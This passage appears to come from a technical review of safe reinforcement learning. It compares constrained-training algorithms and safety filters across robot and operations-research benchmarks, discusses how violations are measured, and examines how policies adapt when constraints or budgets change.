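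Ray and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods enforced constraints better than CPO. Achiam and colleagues had found the opposite in their 2017 experiments, and the theory also suggests that CPO should do better, because it has a bound on violations and Lagrangian methods have none. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failures to approximation errors. However, they tested only the core of the original method, without the learned failure predictor that had nearly cancelled such errors in 2017.

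No constrained method learned to walk safely with the Doggo robot. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5% of PPO's reward and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing. CPO earned 55%, but its excess cost was slightly higher than PPO's. A robot that hardly moves can easily stay within the cost limit, so a low cost means little unless the reward is reported too.

Safety Gym relied on a Python interface to the MuJoCo physics simulator, and the interface's developers stopped updating it after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore rebuilt and extended the suite as *Safety-Gymnasium*. They kept the three robots and the original tasks, and added a racing car, a four-legged "ant", speed limits, tasks with only camera input, and tasks for several agents. They ran 16 algorithms on 54 environments.

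### Later results for CPO and its rivals

Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization*, compared their method with CPO and the two Lagrangian methods. They used three Safety Gym environments, with six seeds each, and two tasks that reward a robot for running in a circle, with four seeds each. CPO earned the most reward in two of the five environments but, they wrote, failed to meet the constraint "in all four tasks". The paper doesn't explain why this count is four rather than five. The Lagrangian methods were too cautious in one circle task and slow to meet the limit in the other.

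The method by Xuan and colleagues met the cost limit in all five environments. When the cost exceeds the limit, the method switches to updates that reduce cost, and it returns to normal updates only after the cost has fallen some way below the limit. Without this mechanism, the cost in one circle task rose to 15, far above the task's limit. Xuan and colleagues haven't proved that the method converges.

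The GUARD benchmark of Zhao and colleagues offers a more uniform comparison, because all eight of its algorithms are based on TRPO and use networks of the same size. Its 72 test setups include drones, robot arms and legged robots. CPO, its projection-based variant and the Lagrangian methods had difficulty avoiding all violations, even though the budget was zero. The Lagrangian group was the safest on average but lost much of the reward on complex robots. The CPO group earned almost as much reward as unconstrained RL but became less safe as the robots became more complex. Both findings agree with those from Safety Gym. The zero budget may explain part of the Lagrangian methods' lost reward, since their multiplier can then only rise.

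The GUARD results are less clear about methods that add a learned safety layer to the policy. In the overall summary, these methods have lower costs than the others, but they rank last for safety in the comparison by category.

In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) replace the expected cost with a learned estimate of future violations. At each update, they compute one direction that raises reward and another that lowers this risk. If the two conflict, the algorithm removes the opposing part of each and combines what remains. They prove that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, every combined update raises reward and lowers risk. The proof doesn't guarantee that the risk falls to any chosen limit.

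The method was tested on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds, and the results were averaged over the last 10% of training. Each table cell gives the "episode constraint violation rate", followed by the reward.

| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone-constrained | 4.91%; 23.72 | 0.48%; 28.61 | 0.30%; 25.06 | 4.49%; 13.86 |
| CPO | 50.17%; 22.37 | 46.89%; 12.68 | 4.79%; 25.67 | 26.12%; 17.70 |
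| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.50%; 19.25 | 48.47%; 25.75 | 3.29%; 21.91 | 17.63%; 3.28 |

The new method had violation rates below 0.5% on two of the four tasks, with rewards close to the best. On RacecarGoal, it had the lowest violation rate of the eight methods tested but earned about a fifth less reward than CPO. Another method earned a reward of 25.86 on that task but had a violation rate of 84%.

Hao and colleagues also tested a vehicle braking towards a fixed obstacle, the same problem as the warehouse robot's. They could compute the true boundary of the safe set and the best possible braking from each of 15 starting states. Their method stopped the vehicle in time from all 15. The objective value to be minimised, which included braking effort and speed, was on average 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped the vehicle every time, but its objective value was 39% above the optimum. PPO-Lagrangian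 failed from at least one state. CPO was therefore safer than a Lagrangian method in this test, unlike in Safety Gym. This may be because its approximations do less harm in a problem with only two state variables.

### Operations problems

Most of these benchmarks involve robots. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) instead provides nine environments from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The problems include running power stations, blending raw materials and managing stock along a supply chain. Several combine yes-or-no decisions with continuous ones, and they can be much larger than robot tasks, with up to 4,280 observed quantities and 272 action components. Ramanujam and colleagues tested several existing constrained-training algorithms and found some of the problems tractable, but others exposed what they call fundamental limitations of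 the algorithms.

Cost has a different meaning in these problems. In the power-station problem, the policy decides which generators to switch on and how much each produces. If it tries to restart a generator too soon after a shutdown, the simulator corrects the decision, much as a post-shield would, and adds a cost. The cost therefore reflects how often the policy proposes an infeasible action, even though the simulated generator never restarts too early.

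The designers also had to decide what counts as a safety constraint. Failing to meet electricity demand reduces the reward in the power-station problem, but in a related problem about where to build new generators, it adds to the cost, which measures constraint violations. A policy can therefore have a low cost in the power-station problem and still cause power cuts that would count as violations in the related problem.

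### Three ways to count violations

Papers on constrained training use at least three measures of safety:

- **Final mean cost** is the average cost per episode of the finished policy. It shows whether the policy meets its budget.
- **Share of episodes with a violation** is the fraction of episodes in which anything unsafe happens. It shows how often a user would see a failure.
- **Training cost** is the total or average cost from the first step of training to the last. It shows how much damage the learning process would do on a real machine.

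None of these determines the others. A final mean cost of 25 can come from as few as one episode in forty, as in the earlier example of the robot pressed against the crate, or from all of them. A Point robot that averages exactly the budgeted cost of 25 per training episode still takes 250,000 unsafe steps in 10,000 episodes.

In the Doggo results from Safety Gym, whether CPO looks safer than unconstrained PPO depends on the measure. Averaged over the six Doggo environments, CPO's final policy had 6.5% more excess cost than PPO's, but its cost rate over the whole of training was 12% lower. By that second measure, CPO would have done less damage to a robot that learned in the real world. The ranking of the two Lagrangian methods across all 18 environments also depends on the measure. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lower excess cost at the end of training and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate,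 though both differences are small for an experiment with three seeds.

An "episode constraint violation rate" could count episodes with any unsafe step or only those that exceed a budget. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian aim to keep the average cost within a budget, so a high rate under either definition doesn't show that they failed at that objective. If a policy's mean cost equals its budget and episode costs vary symmetrically around that mean, about half the episodes will exceed the budget. The rates of 46% to 50% on PointGoal and CarGoal are about what such a policy would produce.

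*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues had argued for also reporting the cost rate, because a lower rate means fewer unsafe events. Stooke and colleagues count only the cost above the budget, but Ray and colleagues count all of it, reasoning that equal total costs usually mean equal risk. They acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

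### What the simulations leave out

Safety Gym simplifies both hazards and sensing. Its hazard circles have no physical effect, so the robot can drive through them undamaged. By default, the robot's distance sensor reads from the simulator's list of objects, with a separate channel for each kind, so the robot never misidentifies an object, as a real camera system might. Ray and colleagues describe the environments as inspired by practical safety problems but not exact simulations of them.

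The layouts vary, but the robot's physics stays the same from training to testing. The benchmark *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) can disturb the robot's control inputs, sensor readings and inertial properties such as mass. Researchers can use it to test whether a controller remains safe when its model is slightly wrong, but they still have to choose which errors to simulate.

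The number of training runs is also small. If one run in ten produced a dangerous policy, three runs would all look safe 73% of the time, and five runs 59% of the time. So few runs can establish that CPO's average cost is far above a Lagrangian method's, but not that a training method is reliable.

Researchers also tune hyperparameters, the settings of an algorithm such as its step size, before they report results. Ray and colleagues did this by hand and warn that their results don't show the best each type of algorithm can achieve. Differences between methods may therefore come partly from better tuning. The trial runs used for tuning also violate constraints, and published training costs usually leave these violations out. On a physical robot, they could cause damage before the reported experiment began.

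A mean cost within the budget can also hide rare but severe failures, and the summary tables make these failures harder to notice by averaging again over seeds and environments.

### Where an average budget is appropriate

For some costs, only the total matters. Suppose every hard stop by a warehouse robot wears its brake pads by the same small amount. A fleet that averages 25 hard stops per shift then needs the same number of new pads whether the stops are spread evenly or concentrated in a few shifts, so the expected total is the right quantity to control. The same is true of energy use, and often of passenger comfort, where one jolt is tolerable but constant jolting isn't.

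Ray and colleagues argue that, for most safety requirements, reducing unsafe events below a certain level no longer makes the system usefully safer. A budget sets that level directly. If it allows 25 hard stops, training provides no incentive to sacrifice reward to get down to five.

This argument weakens when one budget covers different kinds of harm. Safety Gym adds all unsafe interactions into a single cost, so a policy can offset broken vases by spending less time in hazard circles. SafeOR-Gym's power-station problem assigns costs both to changing a generator's output too quickly and to overloading a transmission line. If both count towards one budget, a policy can offset an overload with gentler changes in output, even though the overload may cause a blackout and the gentler changes may only reduce wear. Separate budgets would prevent this, but even a budget for overloads alone would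 limit only their average.

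## Simulation experiments with a filter in the training loop

A safety filter prevents each failure if its model is right, whereas a cost budget limits only how often a robot fails on average. If the filter is on from the first training step, the policy learns only from actions that the filter has made safe. This protects the robot while it learns, but the filter may limit how much reward the policy earns, and the policy may come to depend on the filter.

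### When filtering costs no reward

Oh and colleagues say many people believe that a safety filter reduces reward, and they prove this belief false under certain conditions. Their theorem compares a problem in which the policy itself must meet the categorical guarantee with one in which the policy may propose any action and a filter, treated as part of the environment, corrects the unsafe ones.

Call an action safe in state s if all its possible outcomes lie in the largest safe set, and write φ(s, a) for the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes a. The filter is "perfect" if, in every state of the safe set,

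- φ(s, a) is safe for every proposal a, and
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The first condition keeps the robot in the safe set throughout training, whatever the policy proposes. The argument about reward uses both conditions. Let V(s) be the highest expected total reward from state s onwards. In the filtered problem it satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE V(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows the executed action. If the policy itself must choose safely, the equation is

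V(s) = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γE V(s′)].

The values of φ(s, a) over all proposals a are exactly the safe actions, so the two maxima cover the same executed actions. Because γ is below 1, each equation has exactly one solution, so the two solutions are equal. In cell 2 of the icy track, for example, the robot goes right whether the proposal is "left", "stay" or "right", so the maximum over the three proposals is the value of going right.

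A policy whose reward is within ε of the best in the filtered problem is therefore also within ε of the best safe policy, as long as it keeps its filter. As with shields, the convergence proofs of ordinary RL still apply under their usual conditions, such as enough exploration. Oh and colleagues add the guarantee that the resulting policy is as good as any safe policy can be.

The theorem requires that every run start in the safe set, that the environment's rules stay constant and that rewards be bounded. Its most demanding assumption is a perfect filter. The proof requires the most permissive filter, although Oh and colleagues summarise their result as covering any "sufficiently permissive" one. With a smaller safe set, the same proof shows only that the policy can become the best of those that stay in that set.

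The difference can be large. Suppose the warehouse robot is 4.5 m from the crate, moving at its top speed of 3 m/s, and its goal is a line 0.5 m in front of the crate. Under the largest safe set, it can hold its speed until it is 2.25 m from the crate, then brake at 2 m/s², and it crosses the line after about 1.5 seconds. Under the simpler rule of a 1.5-second time gap, its speed can never exceed d/1.5, where d is its distance from the crate in metres, so it needs at least 1.5 × ln(4.5/0.5), or about 3.3 seconds, no matter how much it trains.

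The theorem also does not cover how fast the algorithm learns. It holds for any safe replacement action, whether the filter picks the nearest one, picks one at random or brakes as hard as it can. If these options perform differently in experiments, the difference must come from how well the algorithm learns from the corrected actions.

### A test with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the theory with the Car robot from Safety-Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the robot drives to a fixed goal past four pillars inside a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle, again inside a wall. Touching a pillar or crossing the wall is a violation and ends the episode.

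A perfect filter was out of reach, because the robot's observations have 40 dimensions in one task and 72 in the other, far beyond what a grid can handle. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate the safety value V of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, together with a fallback policy that tries to keep the robot safe. They built two filters from these networks:

- The value-based filter trusts the network's estimate. It executes the proposed action if the estimate is high enough and the fallback action otherwise.
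- The rollout-based filter uses model predictive shielding. It accepts a proposal only if, in simulation, the fallback policy can then bring the car almost to rest within 100 steps without a violation.

Errors in the network can make the value-based filter accept a fatal action. In the rollout-based filter, a poor fallback policy only causes more rejections, because a stationary car is safe and the filter checks every escape maneuver in simulation before the car needs it.

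The task policy was trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm. Over five random seeds per task, the rollout-based filter allowed no violations. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than plain SAC or CPO. The proof implies zero violations for the rollout-based filter when the simulated escape matches the car's motion, but the result doesn't show how the filter would perform on a car whose tyres the simulator models incorrectly.

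On Goal, both filtered policies earned about as much reward as plain SAC. On Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter earned clearly more than SAC and learned faster. Filtering can't raise the best achievable reward, so this gain must come from the learning process. Oh and colleagues suggest that high speed near the wall causes many crashes in unfiltered training, and that the filter leaves more training time for useful driving. On Goal, the direct route often avoids the obstacles anyway, so there is less to gain from filtering.

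The comparison with CPO is weaker than it looks. Oh and colleagues compared all methods after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, when CPO was still far from convergence. Ray and colleagues trained the same robot for 10 million steps in Safety Gym. Once CPO converged, it matched the other methods on Goal, and on Circle it matched plain SAC but still performed worse than the rollout-based filter. CPO also used networks with 64 neurons per layer, while the other methods used 256, although Oh and colleagues describe the capacity as identical.

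The graphs also omit the earlier training of the fallback policy and the value network, which took 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the task policy's training. The violation counts exclude this stage, although a learner that finds out by trial and error which states are dangerous will probably enter some of them. The method therefore moves the dangerous part of learning into the earlier stage, which has to take place in a simulator. An engineer needs to run that stage only once for many tasks, as long as the robot and its failure set stay the same.

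### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways to correct an action, using the same safe set for each so that any difference in results would come from the correction method. Replacement works like a post-shield and takes the substitute action from either a fallback controller or a random draw among the safe actions. Projection chooses the nearest safe action, as a CBF filter does. Masking works like a pre-shield.

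Masking discrete actions means deleting the unsafe ones and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Krasowski and colleagues found no existing version for continuous actions, so they proposed one that compresses the full range of actions into the safe range. Suppose a robot can command any speed from −3 to 3 m/s, but only −1 to 1 m/s is safe. A proposed speed of 1.5 m/s then becomes 0.5 m/s, and 0.9 m/s becomes 0.3 m/s even though it was already safe. The two ranges must have the same centre, so if speeds from −3 to 1 m/s are safe, the method can use only −1 to 1 m/s, and the robot cannot reverse faster than 1 m/s.

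The corrections also change which actions the policy explores. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the boundary of the safe actions, so the robot tries boundary actions far more often than others. A fallback controller similarly concentrates exploration on the action it chooses. Random replacement spreads exploration evenly over the safe actions, and masking keeps the shape of the policy's distribution.

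The experiments used an inverted pendulum, which the controller has to balance upright, and a simulated drone that hovers in a vertical plane against bounded disturbances. Krasowski and colleagues trained five combinations of algorithm and action type with ten seeds each. None of the filtered runs had a violation, while the unfiltered ones still had some after they had converged. On the drone task, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking. It also intervened much less often than projection. (For masking, their "intervention rate" measures how far the safe range shrinks, so it isn't comparable.)

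This ranking may depend on the two tasks, which both reward the system for staying near the middle of its safe set. When the drone drifts towards the edge, projection makes the smallest correction that keeps it inside, whereas a random safe action will often push it further back. A robot that must pass close to a crate would not benefit from this extra push. Other comparisons that Krasowski and colleagues summarise also gave different results. Ceusters and colleagues (2023) found a fallback controller better than random replacement in an energy system. Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that masking converged slightly faster than projection in automated driving, while Wang (2022) had less success with masking than with projection, perhaps because her masked policy had only three actions.

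After a correction, the algorithm also has to decide what to learn from. Krasowski and colleagues tested four kinds of training record:

- "Naive" records pair the proposed action with the reward that followed.
- "Adaption penalty" records do the same but subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the proposal was unsafe.
- "Safe action" records pair the reward with the action that the robot executed.
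- "Both" uses the penalty record and the safe-action record whenever the filter intervenes.

The penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection, and its reward exceeded the average of the unfiltered runs. Recording the executed action helped with projection but lowered the reward with replacement. This qualifies the advice of Koenighofer and colleagues to credit the reward to the action the robot took. That record is accurate, but some algorithms, including PPO, assume that the recorded action came from the current policy, and an action changed by the filter did not.

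### When different proposals have the same result

Naive records did much worse with projection than with replacement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses a likely cause, called action aliasing. At 1 m from the crate with α = 1, the CBF filter turns proposals of 1.5, 2 and 3 m/s into the same approach speed of 1.0 m/s, so all three lead to the same next state and reward. More generally, projection sends all unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to the boundary to the same boundary point.

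Suppose the best speed at this point is 0.8 m/s and the policy proposes 2 m/s. If the algorithm tries 1.9 or 2.1 m/s, the filter still limits the robot to 1.0 m/s. These trials give no evidence that a lower speed would be better, so the policy can stay at 2 m/s indefinitely.

How this affects training depends on where the programmer puts the filter. One option is to treat it as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do. Many RL algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the future reward of each action, and then adjust the policy in the direction that raises this prediction. With the filter in the environment, an accurate critic predicts the same future reward for all speeds above 1.0 m/s, so in that range it gives no direction for adjusting the policy.

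The other option is to treat the filter as the last layer of the policy. The critic then sees only executed actions, and the algorithm computes how the filter's output changes with its input. For a single CBF constraint, this follows from the formula for the correction. With u = u₀ − ηq/‖q‖² and η = p + q·u₀ + αh, the derivative is

du/du₀ = I − qqᵀ/‖q‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying this by q gives zero, so the policy again gets no direction at right angles to the boundary. For the crate, the derivative is 0 for the forward speed and 1 for the sideways speed. If the pallet on the left limits the sideways speed as well, both derivatives are zero, and the policy learns nothing at all from that state.

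Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is in the policy or in the environment. The training updates are also identical for algorithms with stochastic policies and critics that rate only states. The updates differ when the policy is deterministic. With the filter in the policy, the zero derivative is exact and always present. If the filter is in the environment instead, the critic is flat only if it is accurate, and an imperfect critic may still slope toward better actions.

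The experiments used TD3, an algorithm for deterministic policies, on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, steering a point past obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. Each method was trained seven times. On the drone task, the mean return was −49 with the filter in the environment and −66 with the filter in the policy (returns are negative in these tasks, and higher is better). The corresponding figures were −34 and −51 on navigation, and −16 and −26 on the energy task. The filter in the policy did slightly better only on the pendulum, and several of the runs that used it on the harder tasks never converged.

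### Penalties for intervening

When the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract w‖u₀ − u‖² from the reward, where u₀ is the proposed action, u is the executed action and w is a chosen weight. In the crate example, the penalty is w for proposing 2 m/s and w/4 for proposing 1.5 m/s. This restores the slope that aliasing removed, so the reward rises as the proposal gets closer to the safe speeds.

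Such a penalty may also help reduce chattering. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a policy that ignored its filter kept attempting unsafe actions, and the repeated corrections made the system oscillate. Training with the filter in the loop discourages this only if oscillation lowers the reward. If the reward counts only progress, a policy that oscillates against its filter all the way to the goal can still be optimal.

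In principle, the penalty does not lower the best achievable total reward, because a policy that proposes the best safe actions by itself never triggers it. In practice, a policy explores with random variation, so one that aims exactly at the boundary overshoots about half the time and is penalized. It may then learn to stay further from the boundary than it needs to. Markgraf and colleagues' results for TD3 with the filter in the environment show that the penalty's effect depends heavily on the task.

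| Task | Interventions, no penalty | Interventions, w = 2 | Return, no penalty | Return, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 194 | 46 | −49.4 | −42.8 |
| Energy | 17 | 0 | −16.1 | −20.9 |
| Pendulum | 0.01 | 0 | −11.5 | −45.5 |
| Navigation | 84 | 97 | −34.2 | −48.1 |

On the drone task, the penalty worked as intended, which agrees with the benefit that Krasowski and colleagues found on a similar drone. On the energy task, it eliminated interventions but lowered the return, and on the pendulum, where there were almost no interventions to eliminate, it did great harm. In the navigation task, an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the best safe path runs along the boundary. A strong penalty there lowered the return and increased the number of interventions. Smaller weights did less damage, and w = 0.5 slightly improved the return on navigation. The returns vary widely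 between runs, so small differences mean little, but the drone result clearly doesn't hold for every task.

A penalty in the reward doesn't help when the filter is part of the policy, because the algorithm still multiplies the critic's slope by a zero derivative. Programmers can instead add the distance between the proposed and executed actions directly to the policy's loss. This term moves proposals only as far as the boundary of the safe set, and it ignores later interventions. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a second critic that predicts the total future penalty for each proposal. The second critic worked better than the direct term on the pendulum, drone and energy tasks, where good actions often lie well inside the safe set, but worse on navigation.

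With the better of these two remedies, the filter in the policy matched or beat the filter in the environment on all four tasks, but computing the derivatives made training take roughly 4 to 12 times as long. For a designer who can't spare the computing time, the filter in the environment used without a penalty is a reasonable starting point.

Most evidence on penalties comes from simulation, but Markgraf and colleagues mention experiments with a real quadrotor by Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2025). These confirmed that a penalty proportional to the correction often works better than a constant penalty or none.

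Another option is to tune the filter along with the controller, as Chen and colleagues did with a linear controller and its CBF filter. Their method can change α as well as the controller's gains. When the filter is active at 1 m from the crate, the robot approaches at α metres per second, so changing α alters its speed even though a small change in the proposal does not.

### Taking the filter away

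In all these methods, the guarantee holds only when the policy runs with the filter. In *CBF-RL*, Yang and colleagues ask whether a policy can learn enough from a filter to work without it. They ask this because a humanoid robot has little computing power to spare, and errors in its estimate of its own position can make a filter's output wrong.

Their method filters every action during training and adds a barrier term to the reward. For a proposed velocity v₀ and a corrected velocity v, this term is

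min(η, 0) + exp(−‖v₀ − v‖²/σ²) − 1,

where η is again the amount by which the proposal meets or misses the CBF condition and σ sets the scale of the correction. Both parts are zero for safe proposals. For unsafe ones, the exponential part can't fall below −1 and becomes nearly flat for large corrections, but η keeps falling, so the policy always has a direction in which to improve.

In the crate example, a proposal of 1.5 m/s where 1.0 m/s is allowed has η = −0.5. With σ = 0.5 m/s, as in the paper's navigation experiment, the exponential part is −0.63, and the sum is −1.13. Yang and colleagues multiply the term by 100 in that experiment, so the penalty for one step is 113. A step at full speed straight towards the goal earns a reward of 20, so the penalty for proposing an unsafe speed outweighs the reward for progress.

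Yang and colleagues simulated a round robot that directly chooses its velocity in a flat, walled world with random obstacles and a random goal. They trained four policies and tested them in 1,000 random worlds. Policies trained with the filter were tested both with and without it. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal.

| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
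| Ordinary reward, no filter | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When tested without the filter, the policy that trained with only the filter did worse than the policy that had never had one. Action aliasing may explain this. During training, proposing to drive into an obstacle led to the same motion as proposing to slow down in front of it, so the policy had no reason to prefer slowing down. The unprotected policy crashed during training and learned something from it. Its 51.4% is a low baseline, though. The ordinary reward subtracts only 1 for hitting an obstacle, and a heavier penalty might have produced a better baseline.

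When the policies run without a filter, the barrier reward accounts for nearly all of their success. The success rate was 91.9% after training on the barrier reward alone and 92.7% after training with the filter as well, a difference of eight worlds in 1,000 that could be due to chance. Training with the filter made more difference when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion. Running without the filter, the policy trained with both reached the goal in 91.7% of the worlds, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained on the barrier reward alone. Training with the filter also prevented violations during learning and sped up convergence, which matters most if the robot learns in the real world.

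Removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3% and removed the guarantee. The CBF bound depends on the executed velocity meeting the condition at every step, which the filter enforces by calculation. The trained network only tends to propose such velocities, and no theorem limits how far it may deviate from the condition in situations that training didn't cover. Without the filter, the test supports only a statistical claim about worlds like the 1,000 it used. For robots with enough computing power, the results in the table suggest training with both and keeping the filter.

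### Trials with a humanoid robot

Yang and colleagues also trained policies for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, and ran them on the real machine without a filter or further training. Each policy sets the positions of 12 leg joints 50 times a second. A barrier for the full body would be very hard to find, so they used two reduced-order models. For avoiding obstacles, they modelled the robot as a disc whose velocity can be set directly, and h is its distance from the nearest obstacle. For climbing stairs, h is the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, the vertical face of a step.

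On an obstacle course, the robot used a depth camera to locate obstacles and steered around them even when the operator's commands pointed straight at them. It then climbed stairs made of wooden pallets, with 14 cm risers. It couldn't see the stairs and judged them from the position and motion of its own body. Outdoors, it climbed concrete stairs with 14 and 15 cm risers. Indoors, it went up and down 30 cm steps. With a policy trained without the barrier changes, the robot caught its feet on a riser there and stumbled.

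These trials show that the behaviour can transfer from simulation to a real machine. Yang and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran or how many failed, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. The stair training also rewarded the robot for lifting its feet according to the height of the next step and penalised forces on the swinging foot, which may explain part of the advantage over the other policy. Even with the filter on, the proof would cover only a disc that changes velocity instantly, whereas a walking robot needs time and balance to stop.

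## Adding a constraint after training

When a rule changes after deployment, an engineer who uses a CBF filter can often add an inequality to the filter's quadratic program. A trained policy has no equivalent place to make the change. Each training update adjusts the network's many thousands of weights to increase reward minus penalty, so the reward for reaching the goal and the penalty for touching the crate shape the same weights. Engineers usually deploy only the network, without the cost function and multiplier that defined the limit during training.

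The weights also depend on which states the robot visited during training, because each update averages over those states. The network still outputs an action in states the robot never reached, but that action is a side effect of fitting the visited ones. If the new rule concerns something the policy doesn't observe, such as a painted walkway, the network can't react to it. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats retraining as necessary for adding or modifying a constraint in an RL policy.

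Even a limit that designers know in advance may constrain the policy only weakly. Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026), in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, tested two policies that make a humanoid robot copy human motions. They note that designers often include self-collision in the reward for such policies. In simulation, when the reference motion crossed the arms, the robot still collided with itself in nearly 38% of frames under either policy. This was a hard test, because the reference motion was unsafe and the policy's main purpose is to follow it.

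### A penalty that no longer works

Suppose the warehouse robot can take three routes to its goal. Each step adds a penalty of 1, each contact adds 8, and training finds the route with the lowest expected total penalty. Under the original rule, that is the middle route in the table. The manager then decides that brushing against the loose wrapping on pallets also counts as contact. On the middle route, the robot does this 0.4 times per run on average.

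| Route | Steps | Contacts, old rule | Total, penalty 8 | Contacts, new rule | Total, penalty 8 | Total, penalty 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| Middle | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0.4 | 19.2 | 20.8 |
| Long | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The deployed robot keeps taking the middle route because its weights haven't changed. Retraining it with the new rule and the old penalty doesn't help, because the penalty is too small to enforce the rule. With penalties included, the short route now has the lowest total, at 18, compared with 19.2 for the middle route and 20 for the clean route. Retraining would therefore move the robot to the short route and raise the expected number of contacts from 0.4 to 1.

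The penalty now has to exceed 10, the value at which all three routes tie at a total of 20. Under the old rule, anything above 6 was enough, so a penalty of 8 left a comfortable margin. The penalty needed depends on how many extra steps the robot must take to avoid one contact, which rose from 6 under the old rule to 10 under the new one (4 extra steps to avoid 0.4 contacts). A Lagrangian method would find the new value automatically, but only by running the robot under the new rule and counting violations until the multiplier had risen far enough.

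### A multiplier fitted to one budget

Changing only the budget also requires a different policy, even when the multiplier stays the same. Under the old rule, the right multiplier is 6 for every budget between 0 and 1 contact per run. But the best policy takes the short route half the time with a budget of 0.5, and one time in five with a budget of 0.2. In larger problems, the multiplier usually changes as well.

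*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) explains that changing the multiplier λ makes the critic's predictions wrong. A critic trained on the penalised reward r − λc predicts future reward minus λ times future cost. If the expected future cost in some state is 0.4 and λ rises from 8 to 12, the correct prediction for that state falls by 1.6. The drop differs between states, so the whole network has to adapt, which is slow. Training separate critics for reward and cost avoids this problem, but redefining the cost still makes the cost critic wrong.

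Their remedy is to learn where the robot will go separately from the cost of being in each place. One network predicts "successor features", a discounted sum of the features of future states and actions. The expected cost is then a weighted sum of these features. Suppose the policy spends two steps per run beside a new pallet, and each step there has a 20% chance of contact. Ignoring discounting, the expected cost is 0.4, which the algorithm can calculate once it has learned the 20% from single steps.

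Girstl and colleagues report that their policy adapts to new costs within a few interactions in a simulated maze, though they acknowledge that the maze doesn't represent the full difficulty of modern RL tasks. The new cost must be a weighted sum of features that the network learned earlier, and training freezes these features partway through. The method's predictions, called successor features, describe how the current policy moves, so they have to change once the new costs send the robot along another route.

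### Policies that take the budget as an input

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a single policy that takes the budget as an input along with the state, so an operator can set the budget at deployment. A car could then run with a looser budget on an empty highway than in a crowded city. Training can collect data under only a few budgets, and the paper's algorithm, CCPO, handles the other budgets in two stages.

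The first stage learns critics for reward and cost. For a budget ε, each critic has the form

Q(s, a | ε) = ψ(s, a)·z(ε),

where the vector ψ depends only on the state and action, and the vector z only on the budget. If z varies smoothly, data from a few budgets are enough to estimate it for others.

The second stage calculates a target policy for any chosen budget. With Q_r for predicted reward and Q_c for predicted cost, the target q adjusts the current policy π as follows:

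q(a | s, ε) ∝ π(a | s, ε) · exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/τ).

The target makes actions with high predicted reward more likely and actions with high predicted cost less likely. For each budget, a small convex optimisation finds λ and τ, where τ limits how far the target moves from π. The policy network then learns to imitate the targets for many budgets, including budgets under which the robot has never collected data.

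Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the excess cost at unseen budgets. The bound shrinks as the number of training budgets grows, and it holds at a chosen confidence level for budgets within a range over which the training budgets are evenly spaced. The proof also assumes that the critics split into ψ and z, and that z is close to a polynomial in ε.

The experiments used five simulated tasks, with training budgets of 20, 40 and 60. The tests covered 13 budgets from 10 to 70. Ten of these were new, including four outside the training range. The table gives the average cost above budget for the ten new budgets, followed by the reward. One comparison method adds the budget to the state of an ordinary Lagrangian algorithm (SAC). The other trains a separate policy for each training budget with TRPO-Lagrangian and blends the two whose budgets are closest to the requested one.

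| Task | CCPO | Budget added to state | Blended policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.83; 699 | 6.29; 767 | 5.59; 699 |
| Car-Circle | 1.49; 402 | 12.74; 331 | 9.14; 461 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.47; 626 | 14.97; 699 | 7.23; 292 |
| Drone-Run | 0.33; 456 | 9.96; 355 | 60.39; 464 |
| Ant-Run | 3.25; 660 | 7.76; 626 | 0.03; 605 |

CCPO had the lowest excess cost of these three methods on four of the five tasks. Blending had almost no excess cost on Ant-Run and lost only 8% of the reward, so Yao and colleagues overstate their case when they write that all the simpler methods adapt poorly on the drone and ant tasks, where the motion is more complex. It is also hard to judge performance at the strictest budgets from the averages, because an average excess of 0.83 over ten budgets could come from a single excess of 8.3 at a budget of 10.

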